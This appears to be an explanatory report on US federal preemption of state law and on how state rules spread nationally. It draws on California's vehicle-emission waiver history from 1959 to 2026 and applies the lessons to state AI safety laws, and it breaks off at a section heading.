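# State laws as a route to national technology rules: precedents from cars, tobacco, climate and privacy, and what they suggest for AI safety

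## How a state law can become a national rule, or be overridden

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can both regulate a new technology. States often act first, under their general power to protect residents' health and safety, and Congress may later set one rule for the whole country. The 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* traces this pattern in consumer protection, environmental law and financial oversight.

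Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so advocates of AI safety rules have gone to state legislatures with proposals for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some of these proposals, such as California's SB 53, are already law. The advocates hope that a rule from one or a few states will come to govern the whole country. State rules for earlier technologies show what may happen. Some became national standards, Congress replaced others with weaker rules, and some disputes were never settled.

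### How federal law displaces state law

Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to it. A valid federal law therefore overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, distinguishes three main kinds.

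Express preemption rests on a clause in the federal statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed many federal controls on airlines and barred states from enforcing laws relating to airline "rates, routes, or services", so that no state could bring back the controls Congress had just lifted. Small differences in the wording of such clauses greatly affect how much state law they displace. The phrase "relating to" is broad. The railroad safety statute leaves states more room, because it displaces a state rule only when there is a federal rule "covering" the same subject. The meat inspection statute bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, so a stricter state rule is invalid even if a slaughterhouse could easily obey both.

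Even when a federal statute has no preemption clause, courts may find field preemption, inferring from the density of federal regulation or from an overriding federal interest that Congress meant to leave the states no room. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that the registration of foreign nationals is such a field and struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime to break a federal registration rule, although the provision only repeated an existing duty. But a field can be narrower than it sounds. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, yet in 1983 the Court let California hold up new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because the state's reasons were economic.

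Conflict preemption covers the remaining conflicts between state and federal law. The Supreme Court has illustrated it with a hypothetical example. If federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, no seller could obey both, so the state law would yield. Courts also set aside state laws that people could obey without breaking federal law, if those laws obstruct what Congress wanted to achieve. In 2000, the Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state agencies' purchases from companies doing business with Burma. The state shared the federal aim, but Congress had chosen milder, more flexible sanctions.

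This last branch makes outcomes hard to predict, since judges must infer a purpose that the statute may not state. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not intend to displace the states' traditional powers unless it makes that purpose clear, which should favor the states. But Adkins and colleagues list a series of cases in which the Court ignored the presumption, and after a 2016 decision several appeals courts stopped applying it to clauses that expressly override state law.

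A president alone cannot preempt state law. Preemption requires a federal statute, or a regulation that a statute authorizes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court, but the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, pointed out that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws".

### What a federal law can leave to the states

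Congress can choose how much power states keep. Suppose a state requires every electric space heater sold there to switch itself off within ten seconds of tipping over, and Congress then takes up the subject.

| Form | What Congress enacts | What the state may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | Heaters must switch off within twenty seconds, and states may demand more. | Keep its ten seconds, or move to five. |
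| Federal ceiling | Heaters must switch off within twenty seconds, and states may not demand anything more or different. | At most, adopt the twenty-second rule as its own and enforce it. |
| Waiver | The same ceiling, but a federal agency may exempt a state that applies. | Keep its ten seconds for as long as it has the agency's permission. |
| Moratorium | States may not enforce heater rules for ten years. A federal heater rule is optional. | Wait. If the ban exempts general laws, apply those to heaters as to anything else. |
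| Savings clause | The same ceiling, plus a passage that preserves lawsuits under state law. | Give up its ten seconds, but let a burned customer sue the manufacturer. |

Most of these forms appear in existing statutes. The law on electronic fund transfers is a floor, since a state law that gives consumers more protection does not count as inconsistent with it. Federal vehicle safety standards are a ceiling, since a state may have its own standard on the same point only if it is identical to the federal one. The best-known waiver lets California set its own limits on car exhaust. Congress often adds a savings clause, which can accompany any of the other forms.

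Savings clauses protect state law less than their wording suggests. The vehicle safety statute says that meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone "from any liability under common law", the judge-made law that covers most injury claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs blamed a carmaker for leaving out a driver's airbag. The Supreme Court agreed that the clause kept the statute's express ban from applying to their claim. But it still rejected the claim, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints and a jury verdict for airbags would have removed that choice. In 2011 the Court allowed a similar suit over a rear seatbelt because it found that the choice of belts mattered little to the regulators. A state that relies on a savings clause therefore also depends on how judges interpret the relevant federal rule.

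Moratoria on state laws are rarer. The Internet Tax Freedom Act imposed one on certain state taxes, initially for three years. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a far broader one, which would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, compares the AI moratorium with airline deregulation, which also removed rules without replacing them. But the airline statute left in place state laws on airlines' liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licenses. The AI moratorium would have suspended nearly a whole body of state law without replacing it, and Bullock found no precedent for that combination.

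### Two limits in the Constitution

The anti-commandeering rule limits how Congress can displace state law. Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not give orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A 1992 federal statute had made it unlawful for states to "authorize" sports betting, but it did not make the betting itself a federal crime. In 2014 New Jersey repealed part of its own ban to allow betting at its casinos and racetracks, and the sports leagues sued. The Court sided with New Jersey, reasoning that forbidding a legislature to pass a law is as much an order as requiring it to pass one.

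The leagues had defended the betting statute as ordinary preemption. The Supreme Court replied that in every kind of preemption, a federal law restricts private actors or gives them rights, and it overrides state laws that conflict with it. The airline statute is worded as a ban on state action, but it passes this test because in effect it gives airlines a federal right to set fares subject only to federal constraints. The betting statute could not preempt state law because it neither gave anyone a right to take bets nor restricted anyone who did.

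Lawyers disagree about whether Congress can impose a moratorium on state laws without a federal rule to accompany it. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, take *Murphy* to require an accompanying federal scheme that regulates private conduct. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive and Likely Unconstitutional* adds that, in some scholars' view, even the narrow ban on internet taxes might be held unconstitutional today. Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, argues that no such scheme is needed, because a moratorium gives everyone a federal right to be free of a certain class of state laws, and a right can exist without a regulatory scheme, as freedom of speech does. Riggs still calls broad preemption without a federal standard a bad idea.

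One objection is that a moratorium on new laws would leave older ones standing in some states, so Americans would have no common right to do anything in particular. Riggs answers that the airline statute also targets kinds of laws rather than kinds of conduct, since an airline must still obey state laws unrelated to fares, routes or services. Riggs's reading of the opinion seems the better one, because the opinion treats conferring a right as an alternative to imposing a restriction. Still, the airlines' right came with federal constraints, and the Supreme Court has not yet ruled on a moratorium without any.

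Under *Murphy*, Congress can still offer states a role in a federal program. The surface mining law, for example, let each state run the program itself or leave it to federal officials. Hung (2026) favors a cooperative arrangement for AI, arguing that local experiments are worth keeping.

The other limit comes from the courts and can apply even when Congress has passed nothing. Judges have inferred a restriction on the states from Congress's power over interstate commerce. Companies use this restriction, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, to challenge state laws whose costs fall elsewhere. California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of pork from pigs that had too little room to lie down, stand up, stretch or turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so out-of-state farms bear most of the cost. Pork producers asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice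 control commerce outside the state. The US Supreme Court refused in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It observed that virtually every state law has effects beyond the state's border, and that the producers had conceded that Proposition 12 treats Californian farms no better than others.

Courts can still strike down a state law if it favors local businesses, or if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The justices split on how that comparison applied to pork. Only four joined the part of the opinion that found no substantial burden, and Justice Barrett, whose vote completed the majority, thought the producers had plausibly alleged one. Scholars also differ on how much of the older doctrine remains. Schmitt (2026), in *Rethinking the Scope of State Power*, writes that the Court eliminated the bar on extraterritorial effects,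 while Badger (2025), in *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause*, writes of its "persistence". Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, goes further, arguing that state laws violate the spirit of the Constitution when they fragment a subject that needs one national rule. That view would help AI companies a great deal if courts adopted it, but it is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *Ross*. *Ross* constrains only courts, so Congress could still override Proposition 12, as many pork producers have urged it to do.

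### From one state to the country

A state rule can spread through Congress, through other states or through companies.

Congress may adopt the rule, often at the request of the industry that opposed it. In the late 1980s many states were considering bills on nutrition labels. Food manufacturers feared having to meet different requirements in each state and, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, lobbied for a single federal law. This strategy, called defensive preemption, can backfire on the industry. In this case Congress wrote tough labeling rules and let the states enforce them, though not change them. Some state legislators act in the hope of forcing Congress to legislate, or of having more bargaining power when it does.

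Other states may copy the rule until it covers most of the country without any federal law. In 2024, twenty-two states passed laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images. But states don't always copy one another. Colorado enacted a broad AI law the same year, and by September 2025 no other state had copied it.

Companies may also apply one state's rule everywhere because separate versions would cost more, which scholars call the California effect. The effect depends on how hard it is to vary the product by state. A website can detect where a visitor is and switch a feature on or off. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this ability makes state AI laws easier to defend in court, since complying in one state need not disrupt business in the others. The same ability weakens the California effect, because a company that can easily confine a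 rule to one state has little reason to extend it. A rule about how a company trains a model would be harder to confine than a rule about what the finished product shows users, because one model usually serves customers in every state.

### Sorting the outcomes

The cases in the following sections fall into five groups:

1. Federal adoption with state power kept. Congress takes up the rule and leaves at least one state free to go further, as it did for car exhaust in 1967.
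2. Federal adoption with state power ended. Congress takes up the rule and stops states from adding to it, as with nutrition labels.
3. Spread by copying. Enough states pass similar laws that the rule covers most of the country, and Congress stays out or comes later.
4. A weaker federal law. Congress displaces the state rule and puts a milder one in its place. Vermont's labels for genetically modified food met this fate less than a month after they became compulsory.
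5. Stalemate. Congress passes neither the rule nor a substitute, and state laws continue to differ. AI was in this position at the end of 2025.

Adoption by companies is not a separate group, because it can accompany any of these results and a company can reverse it at will. Instead, it helps determine whether a rule is durable. A durable national standard has reach, strength and survival. Reach means that the rule binds in practice across the country, whether through federal law, many state laws or companies' own choices. Strength means that the national version requires roughly what the original state rule did. Survival means that the standard has outlasted a change of party control in Washington.

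A rule can meet one condition but not another. The federal law on genetically modified food applies nationwide, but it is far weaker than Vermont's, so Vermont did not get a durable version of its own rule. Whether a rule survives takes years to establish and depends partly on whether it is a statute or an agency regulation. Opponents of a statute normally need sixty Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and repeal it. A recent regulation is easier to cancel, because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress do so by simple majority.

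## California's smog rules and the Clean Air Act waiver, 1959 to 1990s

California's limits on car exhaust spread to the whole country, and the state kept the power to set stricter ones. Both results depended on a bargain Congress struck in 1967, after California had been regulating cars for several years.

### Smog and the first limits

Los Angeles industrialized during the Second World War, and its population boomed afterward. In 1947 California allowed counties to create air pollution districts. Los Angeles created the first in the country, which banned backyard incinerators and set limits for smokestacks. In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit of the California Institute of Technology worked out that the key component of the city's smog was ozone, not smoke, and that cars were a major source. Ozone forms when sunlight acts on unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides, both found in car exhaust.

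A 1959 state law gave California's public health director until February 1960 to decide how much exhaust was compatible with public health. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) notes that the law defined health to include "prevention of irritation to the senses". The state's first requirement, in 1961, dealt with unburned gases leaking from the crankcase, the housing at the bottom of the engine. Carmakers could fix the leak with a hose and a valve. In 1964 California set the country's first limits on tailpipe emissions, covering carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) from the 1966 model year on.

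The federal government followed California a few years later. *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), a National Research Council review that Congress requested, describes this as the consistent pattern of the 1960s.

### From special case to national standard

At first the car industry treated California as a special case. In 1964 Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, who led the Senate's work on pollution, asked a spokesman for the Automobile Manufacturers Association what harm it would do to control exhaust in the other 49 states. According to the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Protecting the Environment* (1981), the spokesman conceded that it would do no harm, but said it might be "an economic burden on the rest of the country".

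By 1965 the industry had decided that one federal standard would be easier to meet than fifty state standards. Some federal officials agreed. James Quigley, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, told senators that different rules in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania would drive a carmaker out of its mind. The hearings were still confused. Muskie joked that the carmakers knew how to solve a problem they didn't see, while the department saw it but didn't know how to solve it.

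The Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act of 1965 required the department to set practicable emission limits for new cars as soon as possible. The department largely adopted California's requirements for 1968 models. However, the act did not expressly preempt state standards, and in 1967 Congress heard that several other states were preparing to follow California with their own standards. Carmakers now asked for a single national standard, and the department urged Congress to preempt the states expressly. A House committee accepted the industry's main argument, that carmakers settle their designs far in advance and need consistent answers about what the law will require.

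In early discussions, Congress leaned toward preempting standards in all fifty states. California's delegation asked for an exception, arguing that the state had unusually bad air and had pioneered the controls. Representative John Moss said California could serve the country as "a unique laboratory". The Senate agreed to the exception, partly because it would leave carmakers with only one variation to plan for. In the House, John Dingell of Michigan, the carmakers' home state, tried to remove it. Californians protested loudly, their delegation organized against the change, and the House voted 152–58 to keep the Senate's wording. The Air Quality Act of 1967 included the ban on state standards and the waiver for California, and Congress kept both when it rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1970. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which President Nixon set up that year, took over waiver decisions.

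### How the waiver works

The arrangement is now section 209 of the Clean Air Act, which appears as *State standards* in the U.S. Code. The section first bars states and localities from adopting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles. Courts have read this ban broadly. In 2004 the US Supreme Court applied it to a Los Angeles-area agency that had required local fleet operators to buy cleaner vehicles, holding that a rule for buyers, as well as one for manufacturers, can be a "standard". States keep their power to regulate the use of cars already registered.

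EPA must then waive the ban for any state that had adopted exhaust standards before March 30, 1966. Only California had done so, which means no other state can qualify, although the waiver clause does not mention California by name.

To obtain a waiver, California must find that its standards, taken "in the aggregate", protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. Congress added those words in 1977. Until then, each California standard had to be at least as protective as its federal equivalent, which was a problem because controlling one pollutant more tightly can make another harder to control. Under the new test, California permitted 7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile for most of the 1980s, about twice the federal limit of 3.4, while holding nitrogen oxides below the federal limit. A car that meets California's standards under a waiver counts as meeting the federal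 standards too, so cars sold in California did not also have to meet the federal carbon monoxide limit.

EPA must hold a public hearing if anyone wants one. It may refuse the waiver only on one of three grounds:

1. California's finding that its standards are protective enough was "arbitrary and capricious".
2. California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
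3. The standards are inconsistent with section 202(a), which governs EPA's own vehicle standards. EPA takes this to mean that carmakers must have, or be able to develop, the necessary technology in time and without excessive cost.

These grounds favor the state. A federal appeals court held in 1979 that anyone who opposes a waiver must prove that California fails the test. The House committee that revised the clause in 1977 wrote that EPA was "not to overturn California's judgment lightly".

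EPA has nearly always granted California's waiver requests. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 100 requests since 1967 and only one refusal, in 2008, over greenhouse gases. That count seems to omit some refusals, since the National Research Council cites decisions from 1971 to 1975 in which EPA denied requests wholly or in part. Delay has been a more common problem. In August 1990 California asked to require onboard diagnostics, which warn drivers of faults in the emission controls, on 1994 and later models. EPA agreed in October 1996. California may adopt a standard before it has a waiver but may not enforce it, so a late decision leaves carmakers planning without knowing whether the rule will bind them.

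### Letting other states copy California

Under the 1967 bargain, the other 49 states could use only the federal standards. By 1977 many of them were struggling to meet federal clean air deadlines and wanted to use California's stricter limits. Congress responded with section 177, titled *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas* in the U.S. Code. Nonattainment areas are places whose air does not meet the national air quality standards.

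Under section 177, a state with a federally approved plan for such areas may adopt California's vehicle standards if it meets two conditions. Its standards must be identical to ones for which California has a waiver, and both states must adopt them at least two years before the model year begins. The copying state does not need EPA's permission. The House committee reasoned that this would not burden carmakers unduly, since they had to build cars for California anyway. In 1990 Congress also banned any state action that would force carmakers to produce a "third vehicle", different from both the California car and the federal one.

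Carmakers tested these limits in court. They argued that battery-powered cars designed for California would perform differently in cold northeastern winters, and that California cars needed California gasoline, so other states that copied the standards would in effect create a third vehicle. EPA and the courts rejected both arguments. They also let states adopt some of California's programs without others, as long as the programs were clearly separable. In 1996 a federal appeals court described the result as a compromise in which Congress gave carmakers two standards, when they had feared 51 and asked for one.

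No state used section 177 for more than a decade, until New York and Massachusetts did in the early 1990s. By April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40% of new cars and light trucks.

### From California to the nation in grams per mile

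National Research Council figures show how far the federal government lagged behind California. A car without emission controls emitted about 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons, 90 grams of carbon monoxide and 3.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

| Requirement for new cars | California, model year | Whole country, model year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crankcase controls | 1963 | 1968 | 5 |
| First limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | 1966 | 1968 | 2 |
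| Nitrogen oxides, 2.0 grams per mile | 1974 | 1977 | 3 |
| Hydrocarbons, 0.41 grams per mile | 1977 | 1980 | 3 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 1.0 gram per mile | 1980 | 1981 | 1 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 0.4 grams per mile | 1982 or 1989 | 1994 | 12 or 5 |

The last row is uncertain because the Council's figures conflict. Its list of limits puts California at 0.4 grams from 1982, but the percentages in its chronology imply 0.7 grams in 1982 and 0.4 only in 1989.

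The hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams probably came from Congress rather than California. In 1970 Congress moved ahead of the state and ordered cuts of 90% for 1975 and 1976 models. The federal limits at the time were 4.1 grams of hydrocarbons and 34 grams of carbon monoxide, so a 90% cut gives 0.41 and 3.4. Those limits did not take effect nationally until 1980 and 1981. California enforced the hydrocarbon limit in 1977, so carmakers were already selling cars that met it three years before the rest of the country required them.

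The catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases, has a similar history. In *Pollution standards authorized by the California waiver*, the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, credits its own rules with bringing the converter about. But the 1970 federal act deserves part of the credit, because carmakers began fitting converters when both governments tightened their limits for 1975 models. California's limits were stricter, at 0.9 grams of hydrocarbons and 9 grams of carbon monoxide, against 1.5 and 15 for the rest of the country.

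California has a stronger claim to credit for the next generation of catalytic converters. The early ones removed only hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Three-way converters, which also remove nitrogen oxides, began to appear when California tightened its limits in 1977. The state's 1980 limit of 1.0 gram of nitrogen oxides per mile led carmakers to fit them to every model they sold there. The same limit applied nationwide a year later.

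### The low-emission vehicle program

In 1988 the California legislature told the Air Resources Board to achieve the greatest possible reduction in vehicle emissions. The board responded in 1990 with the low-emission vehicle program, which began with 1994 models. Earlier rules had set one limit for every car. The new program offered four categories of increasing strictness, from "transitional low-emission" to "zero-emission". A carmaker could place each model in any category as long as the average across its sales stayed under a limit that fell every year. For passenger cars the limit began at 0.25 grams of organic gases per mile, not counting methane, and reached 0.062 grams in 2003. A company whose average was below the limit earned credits that it could save or sell to a competitor.

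Carmakers protested that they could not meet the standards in the time allowed. According to the National Research Council, they met them, and by a cheaper method than the board had expected. Most of a modern car's pollution comes out just after a cold start, before the catalytic converter is hot enough to work. The board had assumed that carmakers would need electrically heated converters. Carmakers instead developed materials that could withstand more heat, which let them mount the converter closer to the engine, where it warmed up faster.

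The program's requirement to sell zero-emission vehicles failed. These were to make up 2% of each large carmaker's California sales in 1998, rising to 10% in 2003, and at the time only battery-powered cars could qualify. In 1990 the board estimated that an electric car would soon cost about $1,350 more than a conventional one, but by 2000 its staff put the difference at about $20,000. In 1996 the board dropped the requirement for 1998 through 2002, and it later let carmakers meet much of the remaining requirement with very clean gasoline cars and hybrids.

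The rest of the program became national through section 177. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act set federal limits for 1994 and delayed the next round until at least 2004. Thirteen northeastern states did not want to wait, and in October 1991 they pledged to adopt California's program. By 1993, Massachusetts, New York and Maine had done so. That fall, carmakers offered to sell cleaner cars than federal law required in the 49 states outside California if the northeastern states gave up California's program, especially its electric-car requirement.

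The talks took more than four years. Under the agreement that EPA completed in early 1998, carmakers supplied low-emission cars to the Northeast from 1999 and to the rest of the country from 2001. The agreement went ahead without Massachusetts, New York, Maine and Vermont, which refused to join because they wanted to keep the electric-car requirement and California's rules for heavier vehicles. In 2001 the national average for organic gases was 0.075 grams per mile, close to the 0.073 that California had required a year earlier.

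This was close to defensive preemption, except that the carmakers bargained with the states and EPA instead of asking Congress for a statute. They accepted tighter limits to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The National Research Council concluded that they would have had no incentive to accept those limits without the technology that California's program had produced and the other states' legal right to copy the program.

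EPA then made the gains mandatory through its "Tier 2" standards, which began with 2004 models. It borrowed California's sales-weighted average, choice of categories and reliance on low-sulfur gasoline, but did not include an electric-car requirement. The Council judged that the Tier 2 standards were stricter than they would otherwise have been mainly because California's program had succeeded. It also heard arguments that the federal and California standards had become practically equivalent, although an association of northeastern air agencies still saw a meaningful difference. New cars in 2004 emitted 95 to 99% less per mile than 1967 models.

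### Why the limits spread

Car exhaust limits became a lasting national standard. The federal limits applied to every new car, and at several points they matched California's or came very close. The federal hydrocarbon limit of 1980 stayed in force through two changes of party in the White House, until a stricter limit replaced it.

California's limits spread mainly through federal rules, and in the 1990s through pressure from other states. The most familiar explanation, the "California effect" of the state's large market, accounts for little of that spread. The market was too large for carmakers to leave, so they had to develop the technology, but they did not generally choose to sell the California car everywhere. Congress was still distinguishing it from the "49-state" car in 1990. Onboard diagnostics were a partial exception, since some companies sold California's 1988 version nationwide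 when no federal rule required it.

California also had an agency that could argue with carmakers about engineering. The Air Resources Board, created in 1967, reserves seats for people with expertise in automotive engineering, health and pollution control. It tests technologies itself, and by 2004 it had an annual budget of $130 million. The board could also correct its mistakes. It revised the electric-car requirement repeatedly as batteries fell short, whereas EPA had historically changed vehicle standards only when Congress directed or authorized it to. By the time EPA considered a limit, California had often shown that carmakers could meet it. But the National Research Council found that EPA usually moved first on diesel trucks and off-road diesel engines.

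It also helped that the rules set numerical limits. Anyone with the right equipment can measure grams per mile, and a federal agency can copy the number without adopting the state's whole regulatory system. A numerical limit also lets manufacturers choose how to meet it, which allowed carmakers to avoid the expensive heated converter. The electric-car requirement, however, in practice demanded a particular technology that was not ready.

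None of this would have mattered much after 1967 without the waiver. If Dingell had won, California could not have tightened its limits in the 1970s, and the northeastern states would have had no low-emission program to copy.

Congress can take back part of the states' authority, as it did for small engines such as those in lawn mowers. Legislation of 2003 barred other states from newly adopting California's limits for spark-ignition engines under 50 horsepower. The text, reproduced by the National Research Council, left California's own authority in place and ordered EPA to write national standards for these engines. California could still set limits first, but it had lost the support of other states, which had helped to bring carmakers into negotiations in the 1990s.

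### Who paid for California's experiments

Critics object that California made buyers in other states pay for rules they had no vote on. This is plausible, because a carmaker finds it hard to charge more for one of two cars that differ only in their emission controls. It may instead spread the cost over its whole range, including cars sold in other states. It may spread research costs the same way, and these can be large. General Motors spent an estimated $1 billion developing electric cars that few people bought. When California's Air Resources Board weighs the cost of a rule, it routinely counts only costs within the state.

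Defenders reply that no other state has to adopt California's standards, and that EPA estimates costs and benefits for the whole country before it makes a major standard national. They add that trying a rule in one state first limits the damage when it fails, as the electric-car requirement did, and gives buyers elsewhere proven technology.

This reply works well for the standards that other states or EPA chose to adopt, but less well for development costs, which carmakers can pass on to buyers in states that adopted nothing. Manufacturers guard their cost data closely, and the National Research Council found it difficult to determine who bears what share of the cost. It still concluded that California's program had been beneficial overall and should continue. That conclusion carries some weight because a critic of the program requested the review. The Los Angeles Times' *Challenge to State's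 Clean-Air Rules Rebuffed* reports that Senator Kit Bond of Missouri persuaded Congress to order it, warning that California's rules threatened 22,000 jobs at a maker of lawn mower engines. But the Council based its conclusion on cleaner air and better technology rather than a full accounting of costs, and it recommended a comprehensive study of what state standards cost and who pays.

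## California's greenhouse-gas and electric-car rules, 2002 to 2026

In July 2002 California became the first state to order cuts in greenhouse gases from new cars. It needed a waiver from EPA, as it had for its smog limits. EPA had approved nearly all of the smog waivers, under presidents of both parties. But the federal position on greenhouse gases, and on the electric cars California promoted to cut them, has reversed every time the presidency has changed party.

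| Date | President | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | George W. Bush | EPA refuses a waiver for California's first greenhouse-gas limits, which cover 2009 and later models. |
| July 2009 | Barack Obama | EPA grants that waiver. |
| January 2013 | Barack Obama | EPA grants a waiver for Advanced Clean Cars, a package of smog, greenhouse-gas and electric-car rules. |
| September 2019 | Donald Trump | EPA withdraws the greenhouse-gas and electric-car parts of the 2013 waiver for 2021 to 2025 models. |
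| March 2022 | Joe Biden | EPA restores them. |
| April 2023 to January 2025 | Joe Biden | EPA grants waivers for electric trucks, cleaner truck engines, several kinds of off-road equipment, and Advanced Clean Cars II, which ends sales of new gasoline cars by 2035. |
| June 2025 | Donald Trump | Congress cancels the two truck waivers and the one for Advanced Clean Cars II. |
| June and July 2026 | Donald Trump | EPA sends Congress six more waivers to consider canceling. A federal judge rules against both submissions in September. |

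### Refusal and reversal

The 2002 law required the California Air Resources Board to seek the "maximum feasible and cost-effective reduction" in greenhouse gases from personal vehicles, beginning with 2009 models. The board adopted limits in 2004. According to the timeline in EPA's *California Greenhouse Gas Waiver Request*, the board asked for a waiver in December 2005, and EPA did not invite public comment until April 2007. That month the Supreme Court ruled 5–4, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, that the Clean Air Act lets EPA regulate greenhouse gases from cars. In December 2007 EPA's administrator, Stephen Johnson, told Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger that he would refuse the waiver, and the formal refusal followed in March 2008.

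Johnson refused because he concluded that California did not need the limits to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Smog is worst in places with certain weather, terrain and traffic, but greenhouse gases spread almost evenly through the world's atmosphere. EPA therefore saw no condition specific to California for the limits to address.

President Obama ordered a review six days after taking office, and EPA granted the waiver that July. The Congressional Research Service explains that EPA now considered whether California needed its own vehicle program, not whether it needed these particular limits. EPA had already found many times that California needed such a program because of its smog.

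The statute can be read either way. The test is whether California needs "such State standards", and under the preceding clause the state judges its standards "in the aggregate", which favors looking at the whole program. But on that reading, this ground could hardly ever justify denying a waiver while Los Angeles still had smog. The narrower reading would rule out almost any limit on a pollutant that spreads worldwide, even though the waiver clause does not exclude such pollutants.

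### One fleet for the whole country

Carmakers had sued to stop California's greenhouse-gas limits. By 2009 they also faced fuel economy standards from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and EPA was about to add greenhouse-gas limits of its own. The Supreme Court had told EPA either to decide whether greenhouse gases from cars endanger the public or to give a good reason for not deciding. In December 2009 EPA found that they do. This "endangerment finding" obliged EPA to set limits, because the Clean Air Act requires standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that the agency judges dangerous to health or welfare.

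The Obama administration, California and the carmakers had already agreed that year on what became known as the National Program, which would let a carmaker build a single fleet that satisfied all three sets of rules. The two federal agencies wrote matching standards, first for 2012 to 2016 models and later for 2017 to 2025. California agreed to treat cars that met the federal greenhouse-gas limits as meeting its own, and the carmakers dropped their lawsuit. As part of the wider bargain, EPA gave California the 2013 waiver for Advanced Clean Cars. That package aimed to cut carbon dioxide from new cars by 34% between the 2016 and 2025 model years and raised the number of electric cars that companies had to sell in the state.

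At this point the greenhouse-gas rules had developed much like the smog limits, but faster. California had passed its law in 2002, and ten years later new cars across the country had to meet a federal limit that the state accepted as equivalent. California had little left to enforce separately, but it kept the legal right to set its own standards in case the federal government relaxed its limit.

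Congress had written the 1967 smog bargain into a statute, but the 2009 agreement consisted of regulations, waivers and promises, which a new administration could try to undo without Congress.

### The 2019 withdrawal and the split among carmakers

In 2012 the federal agencies promised to check midway whether the standards for 2022 to 2025 models were still appropriate. EPA confirmed the standards in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. It reversed that conclusion in April 2018, under President Trump, calling the standards too strict. In September 2019 it withdrew California's waiver for its greenhouse-gas and electric-car rules, the only time EPA has taken back a waiver.

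One legal reason came from a 1975 fuel economy law that bars states from adopting rules "related to fuel economy standards". The highway safety agency reasoned that a car's carbon dioxide emissions depend on how much fuel it burns, so limiting one in practice limits the other. On this view, the 1975 law had preempted California's limits all along, regardless of any waiver EPA had granted under the Clean Air Act. For its other reason, EPA returned to its 2008 reading of the waiver test.

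EPA also argued that other states could copy California's standards only for pollutants with local effects. By then, fourteen states and the District of Columbia had adopted the greenhouse-gas limits. They could no longer enforce those limits when California lost its waiver.

Carmakers were divided over the change. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep reducing emissions. *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2026 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, attributes these agreements to the companies' existing investments in updating their fleets and to growing demand for electric cars. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in court. General Motors changed sides in November 2020, after Joe Biden won the presidential election.

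The split makes sense for an industry that designs its products years ahead. A company that had already paid for cleaner cars gained little from looser rules and might lose sales to competitors that had not. Each company also had to guess whether the looser rules would outlast the next election.

In March 2022, EPA restored the California waiver it had withdrawn in 2019, concluding that it had only limited power to rescind a waiver. It went back to judging California's program as a whole, and added that the state needed the greenhouse-gas rules even if they were judged separately. EPA reasoned that climate change was exposing California to worse fires, heat waves and water shortages, and that electric cars would also reduce smog. In 2019 it had objected that the rules would make no meaningful difference to a global problem, but it now said they did not have to "independently solve" climate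 change.

On fuel economy, EPA replied that it can refuse a waiver only on the grounds listed in the Clean Air Act, which do not include a conflict with another statute. The highway safety agency had already withdrawn its own view on the conflict in 2021. EPA's reply protects the waiver, but courts could still find that the fuel economy law preempts California's rules. Federal trial courts in Vermont and California rejected that argument in 2007, but the Trump administration has revived it in a lawsuit against the Air Resources Board. California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) cites that suit as evidence of a wider federal campaign against the waivers.

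A group of states and industry associations challenged the 2022 decision, arguing that Congress may not give California a power it denies to every other state. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2024, noting that no court had applied the principle to Congress's power over commerce. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment on other grounds in 2025 and sent the case back. The case was still on hold in mid-2026 while EPA reconsidered the waiver.

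### How Congress canceled three waivers

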